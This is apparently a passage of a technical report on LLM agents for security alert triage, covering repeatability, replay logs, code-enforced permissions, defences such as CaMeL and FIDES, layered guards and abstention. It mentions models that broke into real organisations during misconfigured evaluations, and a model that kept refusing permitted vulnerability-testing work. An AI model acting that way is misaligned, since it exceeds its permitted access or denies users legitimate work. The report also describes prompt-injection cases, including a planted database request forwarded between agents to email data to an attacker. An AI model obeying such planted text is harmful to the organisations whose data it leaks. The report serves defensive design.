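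In tests on three large models, CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The smallest gains came on a workload based on real traffic, where a few long requests kept running after the others had finished, leaving most of the batch empty. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the fixed size exceeded 64.

The published check of repeatability is fairly limited. Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts per model, alone and in a batch, and all the answers matched, but each had at most eight tokens. The Feynman answers didn't diverge until token 103, so a test this short could miss a similar divergence. A mathematical proof also supports the design, but it depends on the kernels behaving as assumed.

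CoRun suits a large overnight test in which every answer must be repeatable, while LLM-42 suits a live service in which only some must be. A small SOC with its own model may need neither. At 10,000 alerts a day, one arrives every 8.6 seconds on average, so a server that finishes each alert faster than that could process them one at a time, keeping the batch size at one. Alerts would queue whenever many arrived together.

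### Requests that run alone can still differ

Processing requests one at a time does not guarantee the same output for the same input if the server uses a prefix cache. When a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, the cache lets the server reuse the intermediate results for that text. Agents benefit a lot because they resend the whole conversation at every step. In a SOC, every triage prompt may begin with the same long instructions.

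*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested repeatability on 80 multi-step agent tasks with simulated tools, running one request at a time at temperature zero. With the prefix cache off, repeated runs matched exactly, including the probability of every token, in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving program.

With the cache on, agents often took a different course. The effect was much larger for most quantised models, whose parameters take up fewer bits to save memory. For Qwen2.5 7B on llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, the results were:

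| Bits per parameter | Tasks that differed between cached and uncached runs |
|---|---|
| 16 | 37.4% |
| 8 | 59.5% |
| 4 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 77.1% |

Stored and recomputed results probably differ because the server adds the numbers in a different order. Quantisation made near-ties only slightly more common, but it made the differences between stored and recomputed results several times larger. Converting the 4-bit parameters back to 16 bits, which doesn't restore the lost precision, reduced the rate to 33.4%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from how llama.cpp calculates with quantised parameters rather than from the rounding itself, and other programs may behave differently.

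Repeated runs with caching could also give different results, because llama.cpp keeps a second cache of whole conversations, which is on by default. When the researchers repeated the run with the 4-bit model, results changed on 31 of 80 tasks with this second cache on and on one task with it off. An agent's decision on one alert could therefore depend on which alerts the server had processed before it.

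Turning off all cache reuse solves the problem but can be expensive. Research cited in *Same Request, Different Answer* found that caching cuts the cost of long agent tasks by 41% to 80%, so running them without it would cost about 1.7 to 5 times as much. A cheaper option is to put the cache into a known state before each task. The paper did this by turning off the second cache and sending a fixed prompt before every task, and the results were then the same whatever order the tasks ran in.

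These differences had little effect on correctness in the one test that could measure it. On 500 school maths problems, the 4-bit model's cached and uncached answers differed 45% of the time, but only 12 changed between right and wrong. Nine of those were right only with the cache and three only without it, a split that could easily be due to chance.

### What repeatability is good for

A repeatable system lets engineers replay a case. If an agent closed an alert that turned out to be a real attack, they can reproduce the wrong verdict, then change one thing at a time to find the cause. An auditor can also check that a recorded verdict came from the model and evidence in the record.

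Repeatability also makes regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work, much easier to interpret. Suppose a team tries new instructions on 500 old alerts and 20 verdicts change. If the system is repeatable, the new instructions caused all 20. If about 12 verdicts would have changed anyway, as in the maths test, the team can't tell which ones to investigate.

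Repeatability does not make a verdict correct. The Gemma model that labelled every case benign was perfectly repeatable on that test. Pinhanez and colleagues counted how often consistent answers were wrong:

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 14% |
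| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 19% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.3 | 99% | 29% |

Mixtral was the most consistent of the four models, but it also had the largest share of wrong answers among its consistent answers. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between runs was better evidence of a correct answer at the higher temperature, because more of the doubtful answers varied. However, this pattern did not hold for most models on a second test, which covered medical knowledge.

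Fixed verdicts can also help an attacker. In the first section's example, the model had a 30% chance of labelling a malicious alert correctly at temperature 1 and no chance at temperature zero. If an intruder triggers that alert ten times, the chance that the model labels it malicious at least once is 97% at temperature 1 and still zero at temperature zero. Random verdicts are a poor defence, however, because they would also flag many more harmless alerts.

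A repeatable system is guaranteed to give the same output only when the input is identical. Two alerts from the same attack will have different timestamps and perhaps different hostnames, so they can get different verdicts. SOCs rarely see identical input twice outside tests and replays, so repeatability does little to make daily verdicts consistent across similar alerts.

Updates can break repeatability too. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, point out that a provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name. They note that OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" output and returns a fingerprint with each answer to help customers notice changes. A team that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model avoids surprise updates, but still needs to keep the rest of the system unchanged. CoRun's guarantee, for example, does not hold across different processors,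 software versions or ways of splitting the model across processors.

### The argument against fixed outputs

Joshi and colleagues argue that repeatable output is the wrong goal for most uses of language models. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides them. At temperature zero, an alert with a 51% probability of "benign" gets the same label as one with 99%.

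They report that testing with one fixed answer per prompt makes models look more reliable than they are. Models that appeared perfect on standard prompts often failed when the prompts were reworded, and some dangerous answers appeared only after repeated sampling. Fixed output also rules out methods that compare several lines of reasoning. They propose two other goals, which are to keep the proportions of different answers stable and to keep an answer's meaning the same even if its wording changes. The second is closer to what a SOC needs from triage, where the verdict matters more than the exact explanation.

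These are good reasons not to judge a model by one run per alert, but weaker reasons to accept uncontrolled rounding differences. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits. A team can have both varied samples and exact repeatability, because a system such as CoRun can sample at any temperature and still repeat each answer from its seed. The team can run an alert with 20 different seeds to see the range of answers, then replay any of those runs exactly.

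It makes sense for a team to run each test alert many times before deployment, with different seeds and wordings, and look for verdicts that change. In daily operation, the team can run each alert once, with fixed settings that make the result repeatable. Gond and colleagues similarly argue that evaluation and auditing need repeatable output, while creative work benefits from variety.

A system set to give the same output every time can still show some of its uncertainty by recording the probabilities of "benign" and "malicious" along with the verdict. This works best when the model gives its verdict straight away. If it reasons first, it may give the verdict a probability near 100% only because it has just written an argument for it. Another run might have argued for the opposite verdict with equal confidence, and only repeated sampling would reveal that.

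### Why an agent can still vary

An agent can behave differently from one run to the next even when its model is repeatable, because the model's later inputs depend on what the agent's tools return. A search for logins in the past 24 hours returns different results tomorrow. A threat-intelligence service may have reclassified an address since the last run, a colleague may have closed a related ticket, or a slow query may have timed out. Many agents also put the current date in the prompt or save notes from earlier cases. Each of these changes the model's input, which can change its output.

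Differences also tend to start early, so they can affect more of the investigation. In the tasks that changed in *Same Request, Different Answer*, the first difference typically appeared within the first few of about ten requests.

To repeat a whole investigation, the replay program has to return the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again. This is also safer, because a live replay could lock an account or delete a file a second time. If the agent makes a tool call that isn't in the record, the replay should stop, because the new run has already departed from the old one.

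### What a replay log must contain

The log needs everything that can affect the answer, including settings that users normally never see:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received at each step, including its instructions | A single changed character makes it a different input |
| Every tool call and its raw result, including errors and timeouts | The replay returns these instead of calling the tools |
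| The date and time given to the agent, and any notes from earlier cases | Both can change the prompt |
| A checksum (digital fingerprint) of the model file and its number format, or the provider's version and fingerprint | Shows whether the model has changed |
| Temperature, seed and other sampling settings | Needed to repeat the random choices |
| Versions and settings of the serving software and drivers, and the type and number of processors | Any of these can change the arithmetic |
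| Cache settings and the number of reused tokens | Reused results can change the answer |
| The output tokens and their probabilities | Shows where a replay first differs and whether there was a near-tie |
| The output schema, validator rules and guard thresholds | The surrounding program may have changed or blocked the model's answer |

The number of reused tokens is only a partial record of the cache, because it doesn't show which earlier request produced the stored results. Turning caching off or starting each case from a known cache state, and then checking that this worked, is safer. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the server's command for clearing the cache reported success but left the stored results in place. The researchers noticed only because they checked how many tokens the server was reusing.

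Storing the text is manageable. If an investigation uses 32,000 tokens at about four characters each, 10,000 investigations a day produce roughly 1.3 gigabytes each day before compression. Access is a bigger concern, because the log may contain passwords, personal data and any instructions an attacker planted in the evidence. If a team later asks a language model to review old cases, it would expose that model to the same prompt injections.

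The best test of a log is to replay a few cases from it every week. If a replay gives a different output although nothing in the record has changed, the log is missing something or the system isn't as repeatable as the team thought. With a frontier model run as an online service, the customer usually can't control the batches, the cache or the hardware, so the team may not be able to reproduce the answer even from a complete log. The recorded output is then the only reliable evidence of what the model wrote, so the team has to save it at the time.

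## Leaving decisions and permissions to ordinary code

A replay log shows what an agent has already done. To limit the agent beforehand, engineers can move some decisions from the model into ordinary code. The model proposes a search, a verdict or an action, and a conventional program decides whether to carry it out. This can keep an agent within bounds even when the model is wrong or an attacker is steering it. Some systems built this way are also much more accurate than the same model alone, though the tests rarely show how much of the gain comes from the code.

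### The division of labour

The program decides which steps run and in what order, which tools exist, what each tool may touch and what counts as a confirmed finding. The model handles work that is hard to write as rules, such as reading free text, choosing what evidence to look for and explaining what that evidence means.

Permissions set in code restrict an agent more reliably than instructions in a prompt. Telling an agent never to delete files makes deletion less likely, but giving it no delete tool and no permission to delete anything makes deletion impossible. Cisco's Antares models, for example, are limited by their read-only tools.

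### One alert, step by step

Suppose an invented triage system receives an alert about 40 failed logins to the account `j.meyer`, followed by a successful one from outside the company. It always goes through the same stages:

1. **Overview.** The program runs a standard query that counts recent events and lists the most active addresses.
2. **Plan.** The model reads the alert and the overview, then chooses from a list of prepared queries, such as `failed_logins(user, start, end, limit)`.
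3. **Validation.** Each argument has a type. The user must exist in the company directory, the times must fall within a day of the alert, and the limit must be a whole number from 1 to 50. The program rejects anything else.
4. **Search.** The program runs the query through a read-only account and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed.
5. **Verdict.** The model chooses one of the permitted labels, which constrained decoding can enforce. The program can add conditions, such as refusing "benign" if every search failed.
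6. **Action.** The model may propose an action, and the program checks it against a policy.

The program passes the arguments to the database as values and never as part of the command, which prevents SQL injection. The policy for the last stage might look like this:

| Proposed action | What the program checks | Result if the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a ticket | The ticket belongs to this alert | Runs at once |
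| Lock an account | The account appears in the alert, is not on a protected list, and the system has locked fewer than five accounts in the past hour | Runs at once, because an administrator can undo it |
| Wipe a laptop | The laptop appears in the alert | Waits for a person's approval |
| Change a firewall rule | – | Impossible, because no such tool exists |

An intruder could try to log in under a username containing an instruction to lock every account in the security team. Even if the model follows it, the program won't lock accounts that don't appear in the alert. This limits the damage, but an intruder may still get the model to wrongly label the alert "benign".

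For an irreversible action, the approver should see the exact command and its arguments instead of the model's description of them, and the program should run only that command. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn that frequent requests for confirmation can tire people out and expose them to manipulation, which is a good reason to reserve approval for irreversible actions.

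### Four models in a fixed workflow

Eilertsen and colleagues, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tested a workflow with similar stages. One call to the model planned the searches, another summarised the results, and a third returned either a verdict or a request for one more round. The planner could choose up to four prepared queries, write one of its own, and pick keywords for a text search. The program accepted the model's own query only if it was a single read-only command on one table with a limit on the number of results.

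For comparison, each model also gave a verdict from only the alert and an overview of the network logs. The table shows the results for 100 runs per model on a malicious case and 100 on a benign one:

| Model | Malicious case flagged, overview only | Malicious case flagged, workflow | Benign case cleared, workflow | Benign case "uncertain", workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
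| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 85% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 52% | 48% |

The average for the malicious case rose from zero to 93%, and only two of the 400 workflow runs on the benign case ended in a false alarm. GPT-5-mini, the strongest model on the malicious case, never cleared the benign case, so it would have left every alert for an analyst.

Eilertsen and colleagues write that all the models called the malicious case benign, but their results table shows that about two thirds of the verdicts behind the zero in the first column were "uncertain".

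The 93% also comes from repeated runs of a single case, so it measures how consistently the models solved that case rather than their general accuracy. All the malicious runs used the same half-hour of logs from one attack on a web server, and the alert was an invented message that read "Suspicious behaviour". The models might do much better or worse on a hundred different attacks.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the workflow. The models that relied on the overview saw only network logs. They never saw the clearest evidence, 286 failed logins to one account, which came from a text search of other logs. The planner was also instructed to look for repeated login failures and malformed web requests, both present in this attack. Much of the difference may have come from the extra evidence, although Help Net Security attributed it "almost entirely" to the structure around the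 model. Giving a model all the search results in one prompt, without the workflow, would have helped to separate the effect of the workflow from that of the extra evidence.

### The same access to evidence

Tsegai and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested their own system, AIDA, against five ordinary approaches that had the same model (GPT-4.1), logs and search tools. AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks, while each of the ordinary approaches missed over 40%.

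In AIDA, a model called the Strategist requests searches and proposes a verdict. A second model challenges the verdict and a third makes the final decision. Only the Executor, an ordinary program, accesses the SIEM. It checks the arguments of each request, runs the search, retries temporary failures and adds the result to a record that nobody can overwrite. The program also fixes the order of the stages and limits each alert to three rounds of five searches.

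The record distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed, and AIDA's instructions treat an empty result as a gap in the evidence unless it supports a harmless explanation. This addresses a common mistake in the ordinary approaches, which often dismissed attack alerts after retrieving no records. Of their 602 missed attacks, 211 came from such investigations, and four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which they had no records. With AIDA, no attack alert reached a final decision without any records.

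Tsegai and colleagues also removed parts of AIDA and tested it on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks:

| Version | Attacks caught, of 54 | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist and Executor only | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Full system | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall. On these alerts, the two reviewing models reduced false alarms but caught no additional attacks, and they made the system about five times as expensive to run. Most of the reduction in missed attacks therefore seems to come from how AIDA gathers and records evidence. The test doesn't show whether the Executor's code or the Strategist's instructions contributed more. The researchers had tuned the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated network, and they report no similar tuning for the five ordinary approaches.

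On a second simulated network from the same collection, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

The choice of model still matters a lot. AIDA performed as well on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B as it did with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, which Foundation-Sec is built on, AIDA caught only 5 of the 54 attacks. A team using Foundation-Sec in a similar workflow would need to check that Cisco's extra training had fixed this problem.

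Neither AIDA nor the Oslo workflow faced prompt injection in these tests.

### Finding flaws with and without a procedure

In vulnerability search, a program can sometimes confirm a finding by trying it. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, along with their own SuperIntel security models, in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* Those models have 80 billion parameters, four times this report's limit for a small model, although one can run on a single high-end processor.

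Before testing a procedure, they measured how well models judge code by reading it. Each model received 150 functions (short units of code), 78 of them vulnerable and 72 harmless:

| Model | Harmless functions flagged | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense | 7 | 9.7% | 84.6% |
| Codex 5.3 | 11 | 15.3% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 27.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24 | 33.3% | 74.4% |
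| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 36.1% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 43.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 45.8% | 89.7% |

The specialised model raised the fewest false alarms, but it beat Codex by only four functions, which could easily be chance. The test dates from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Even the lowest false-positive rate here would create a lot of work in a real project. If 10 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, the SuperIntel model would find eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 96 others. Sonnet would find about nine and wrongly flag about 427. A model's reading of the code alone is therefore a poor basis for a confirmed finding.

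Dahiya and colleagues then built five web applications with 118 known vulnerabilities and had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search for them without access to the source code. They tried four set-ups:

| Set-up | Vulnerabilities found, of 118 |
|---|---|
| A simple request to test the site | 17 (14%) |
| The same, with a browser and a web-testing tool added | 36 (31%) |
| The added tools and a written procedure for each type of flaw | 83 (70%) |
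| Procedures built into a program, which also confirms the findings, without the added tools | 68 (58%) |

These totals are calculated from the results for each application. The paper's summary gives 4–8% and 10–19% for the first two set-ups, which don't match its table.

The rise from 36 to 83 is good evidence that a procedure helps, because the agent and the tools stayed the same. The procedures required the agent to keep separate logins for different users, go through every address in the application systematically and compare responses before reporting a flaw. However, one team created the applications, the flaws and the procedures, so the procedures may suit these flaws unusually well. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 vulnerabilities with the same procedures and produced 45 false reports. GPT-5.4 could not finish because it kept refusing.

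Dahiya and colleagues argue for specialised models, but the gains in this table come from changes around a general-purpose agent. They say the program finds a similar number of flaws with SuperIntel's models, but that wouldn't be an independent test because they also use the five applications as training environments for those models.

### Can a program be wrong about a confirmed flaw?

In the last of the four set-ups, the model explores the application and writes test inputs, but code decides whether an attack worked. One common flaw lets a user read someone else's data by changing a number in a web address. To confirm this flaw, the code logs in as two users and requests one user's record from the other's account. It reports the flaw only if the response contains the record owner's data, a normal response does not contain that data, and the page is not just a generic shell.

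Dahiya and colleagues write that this kind of check cannot produce false positives "by construction". It does remove one source of error, because a convincing explanation from a model is no longer enough to report a flaw. But the program confirms only that its conditions hold. If two coworkers share a project, one may be allowed to read the other's documents, and the program could report this intended behaviour as a flaw. It could also compare two pages incorrectly.

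The same paper gives the system a false-positive rate of under 20%, which contradicts the claim that false positives are impossible. It doesn't include the counts behind that rate. If the rate is the share of reports that are false, the system could have produced up to 16 false reports alongside the 68 real ones.

The paper gives no count of Claude Code's false reports without the programmed check, so it is also unclear how much precision the check added. The system found 15 fewer vulnerabilities than the written procedures did. The check may have rejected some real flaws, but the system also lacked the browser and the web-testing tool, so the comparison can't show why it found fewer. The published breakdown for two applications doesn't explain the difference either. It lists 18 of 18 flaws found in one and 12 of 12 in the other, although the applications contain 32 and 21.

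Confirming a finding with code is still valuable because an engineer can inspect the rule and rerun it. A report should name the condition the code tested, such as "user B received user A's invoice", so that someone who knows the application can judge whether that behaviour is a flaw.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A fixed workflow limits which actions are possible, but injected text can still influence which one the model chooses. Other defences try to prevent that. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) groups them with defences that move enforcement outside the model.

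CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known example. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program before the agent reads anything untrusted. For a request to summarise a phishing report and send it to the Tier 2 analysts, the program might be:

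```
report = read_report(ticket)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", report)
send_message("tier2", summary)
```

A quarantined model reads the report but has no tools. If the report contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to an outsider, the quarantined model may copy it into the summary. The instruction can't add a step to the program because the privileged model never sees it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

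Untrusted data can't add steps to the plan, but it can change the content of a value and affect which branch runs if the program already contains a choice. In the example, an attacker could make the summary empty or misleading. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that protection against such manipulation depends on additional policies. A policy might block an email containing confidential documents if the recipient has no right to read them, even when injected text supplied the address.

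CaMeL suits tasks that the model can plan in advance. In an investigation, the next search often depends on what the last one found. FIDES, Microsoft's system by Costa and colleagues, lets the agent plan as it goes by giving each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, and the permitted readers of combined data x and y are

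readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a staff record, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a log, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

FIDES stores untrusted text under a variable name and gives the planning model only the name. The program checks the labels before each tool call. For instance, it can require that only trusted data determines who receives a message, while allowing untrusted text in the message itself.

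When planning depends on the hidden text, the planning model can send a question about it to a separate model that has no tools. Constrained decoding limits the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. An attacker may be able to change the answer, but can't use it to pass a new instruction to the planning model.

In triage, though, an attacker may need only one wrong answer. If the question is "Does this login look suspicious?", changing "yes" to "no" can close the alert. Keeping instructions away from the planner protects the agent's actions, but not necessarily its verdict. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that such exceptions for short answers weaken the formal guarantee, and that FIDES's own evaluation did not use them.

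### How many tasks the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded with the policies on.

This result assumes nearly perfect labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. A SOC has no list of future attacks, so it would have to decide for itself which log fields an outsider can influence.

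The protection also prevented many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share that each agent completed when there was no attack:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, policies on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

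Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same policies. Its rate was 34 points lower than the unprotected agent's, a loss of about four tasks in ten. Some of these losses came from mistakes, such as GPT-4o confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so a current model would probably lose fewer tasks.

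Some tasks would fail even with a better model because they require what the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks, for example, asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In a SOC, a request to carry out the steps in a ticket would fail in the same way if an outsider could have written the ticket. The policy could block a larger share of the work in a SOC than in the office tasks, only 5% of which required the agent to choose its steps from what it had read.

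CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks. However, *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, because the programs it writes are longer than an ordinary tool call.

### When agents call each other

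A set of agents can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted a request in the database to email the data to an outside address.

CaMeL worked as intended in the first two agents, and neither changed its plan. But the coordinating agent put the summary, including the attacker's request, into its instructions to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the coordinating agent sends as a trusted request from its user, so it sent the message to Julie and also emailed the data to the attacker.

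The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and data between agents. In tests with five models, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are close because the benchmark's standard attacks rarely exploit the gap that multi-CaMeL closes, but an attacker who knows about it could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

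A SOC could easily recreate this problem. If an investigating agent summarises a suspicious email and passes the summary to an agent that can lock accounts, the second agent should receive the summary as data and take its instructions only from a trusted source.

### Actions and attacks that nobody foresaw

Rules cover only the cases their writers anticipated. An attack may leave traces in logs that no prepared query searches, and the vulnerability tester by Dahiya and colleagues looks for only 18 families of flaw. Letting the model write some of its own queries, as the Oslo workflow does, covers more cases but gives the program more to check. A permitted search can also be too narrow, as in the one attack that AIDA missed on the second network. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once and found only the original alert, and all three models accepted the wrong conclusion.

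Rules can also go out of date. *REFINE* (2026) notes that a SOC's triage criteria change over time, while the systems the paper reviews apply static policies. If a company starts using a new remote-access service, a rule that treats such connections as suspicious may produce hundreds of false alarms.

Permitted actions can cause harm too, alone or in combination. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), if an agent is allowed to send email, controlling which services it may use can't by itself stop an injected instruction from sending sensitive data in a plausible message. Tracking who may read the data helps here, but not in every case. In the invented triage system, an intruder could deliberately fail to log in to the accounts of five incident responders. Each account would then appear in an alert, and the system could lock all five within an hour without breaking a rule.

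A policy can catch some of these combinations if it considers the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. Costa and colleagues say it would be straightforward to extend FIDES in this way. Someone still has to think of the dangerous sequence first. FIDES also doesn't stop an observer from inferring information from the agent's behaviour. For example, if the agent contacts an outside company only when it finds a breach, the contact reveals the breach.

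### Wrong settings

A correct program can enforce the wrong policy. An engineer might label an attacker-controlled log field as trusted, leave an administrator off the protected list, or give the agent an account with more rights than the policy assumes. The program will then apply the mistake to every alert. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

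The agent's account permissions and the network rules should therefore also enforce the important limits, so that one wrong setting is not enough to cause damage. A team can also test the limits without a model. A short script can log in to a test system with the agent's credentials and try every forbidden action, such as locking a protected account or contacting an outside server. If any attempt succeeds, the configuration is wrong. The team should run the script again after each change to the tools, accounts or network, because any of these changes can open a gap even if the policy stays the same.

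## Routing, abstention and human review

A second guard, a larger model or a human reviewer can back up a model, just as account permissions can back up a policy. The backup helps most when it fails on different cases from the first check, but the two often fail on the same ones.

### Two guards in a row

Suppose one guard misses a share p₁ of attacks and another misses a share p₂. The share that gets past both is

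p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same texts. For two guards that each miss 10%:

| Correlation | Attacks both miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 (same cases) | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second guard removes slightly less than half of the misses, instead of nine tenths.

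False alarms add up because the system blocks a text if either guard flags it. If each guard flags 5% of harmless texts, the system blocks 9.75% of them when the false alarms are independent and 10% when they never overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They estimated from tests of each safeguard alone that all seven together would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the actual rate was 83%. Many of these prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary text should be much lower.

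### Why guards fail together

Some attacks are harder to stop than others, whatever the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which ones succeeded. Attacking the unprotected model twice gave a correlation of 0.62 between the two sets of results, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. For pairs that did not include the guard model, differences in how easily the model answers each request explained 71% of the association. The 0.62 can't be used in the formula above because the attack adapted its wording to each safeguard, and the formula applies only when both guards judge the same text.

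Two guards can also make the same mistakes if their training examples came from the same large models or if they share a base model. *ThinkGuard* (2025) notes that Aegis Guard, a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, behaves much like the original. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate.

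Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since an event that nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

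A SOC can measure how often two guards miss the same attacks by running both on the same 200 known attacks. If each guard misses 20, about two attacks would get past both if their misses were independent, and about 11 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. A permission check in ordinary code is often a better second layer than another guard, because the wording that fools a guard has no effect on the check.

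### Sending hard cases to a larger model

In routing, a small model handles every case and sends a share q to a frontier model. The average cost per case is

C = c_small + q × c_frontier

With the costs from Cisco's vulnerability-search test, about $0.002 per task for Antares-3B and $0.28 for GPT-5.5, and a q of 20%:

C = 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.28 = $0.058

That is about $0.06, roughly a fifth of the cost of sending everything to the frontier model. The small model accounts for only $0.002 of it, so the total depends almost entirely on q.

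The accuracy depends on which cases the small model sends. Suppose it gets 1,500 of 10,000 cases wrong and sends 2,000 to a frontier model, which corrects two thirds of the errors it receives and adds none:

| Cases sent to the frontier model | Small model's errors among them | Errors left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 300 | 1,300 | $580 |
| 2,000, including half of the errors | 750 | 1,000 | $580 |
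| 2,000, including all of the errors | 1,500 | 500 | $580 |
| All 10,000, without the small model | – | 500 | $2,800 |

The saving is therefore real only if the small model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, because confident mistakes never reach the frontier model. The frontier model must also be able to correct the cases it receives, which is less likely if the two models make the same mistakes.

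Routing also brings back some problems of relying on an outside service. The frontier model may refuse a case, so the program needs a rule for handling refusals. Some of the SOC's logs also leave the company. An attacker who can produce many doubtful alerts can drive up the bill, so the program should limit daily spending and send alerts beyond that limit to a person.

### Abstention and its price

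Abstention means returning "uncertain" and passing the case on instead of giving a verdict. It matters most when a model can close alerts without review. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested such a model. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection system had caught disappeared from the analysts' queue.

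To abstain, a system needs a confidence score for each verdict and a threshold below which it gives no verdict. Raising the threshold lowers the share of cases the system answers and, if the score is reliable, the share of those answers that are wrong. A team can plot these two shares against each other and choose a threshold from the curve.

Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, measured three points on such a curve at the security company CrowdStrike. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to reason about alerts from Windows computers and label them benign or malicious. The probability the model assigned to its label was useless as a confidence score, because the preceding reasoning already supported that label. They therefore trained a second copy of the model to estimate the probability that the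 label was correct, given the alert, the reasoning and the label.

CrowdStrike's analysts were comfortable with automatic closing if 98% of the closed alerts were truly benign. The researchers set the threshold on two weeks of data and tested it on the week that followed:

| Confidence required | Benign alerts closed, first two weeks | Closed alerts that were malicious | Benign alerts closed, next week | Closed alerts that were malicious |
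|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80.0% | 2.0% | 64.8% | 9.2% |
| Medium | 84.4% | 5.0% | 74.0% | 12.8% |
| Low | 84.6% | 5.4% | 74.6% | 13.3% |

Within a week, the error rate at the strictest setting was more than four times the agreed limit. A simpler model that gave a label without reasoning closed only 21.8% of benign alerts, but 1.7% of the alerts it closed were malicious, which was within the limit. Khanna and colleagues emphasise that their system closed 43 percentage points more of the benign alerts, but their system exceeded the limit. They recommend continued monitoring and regular recalibration.

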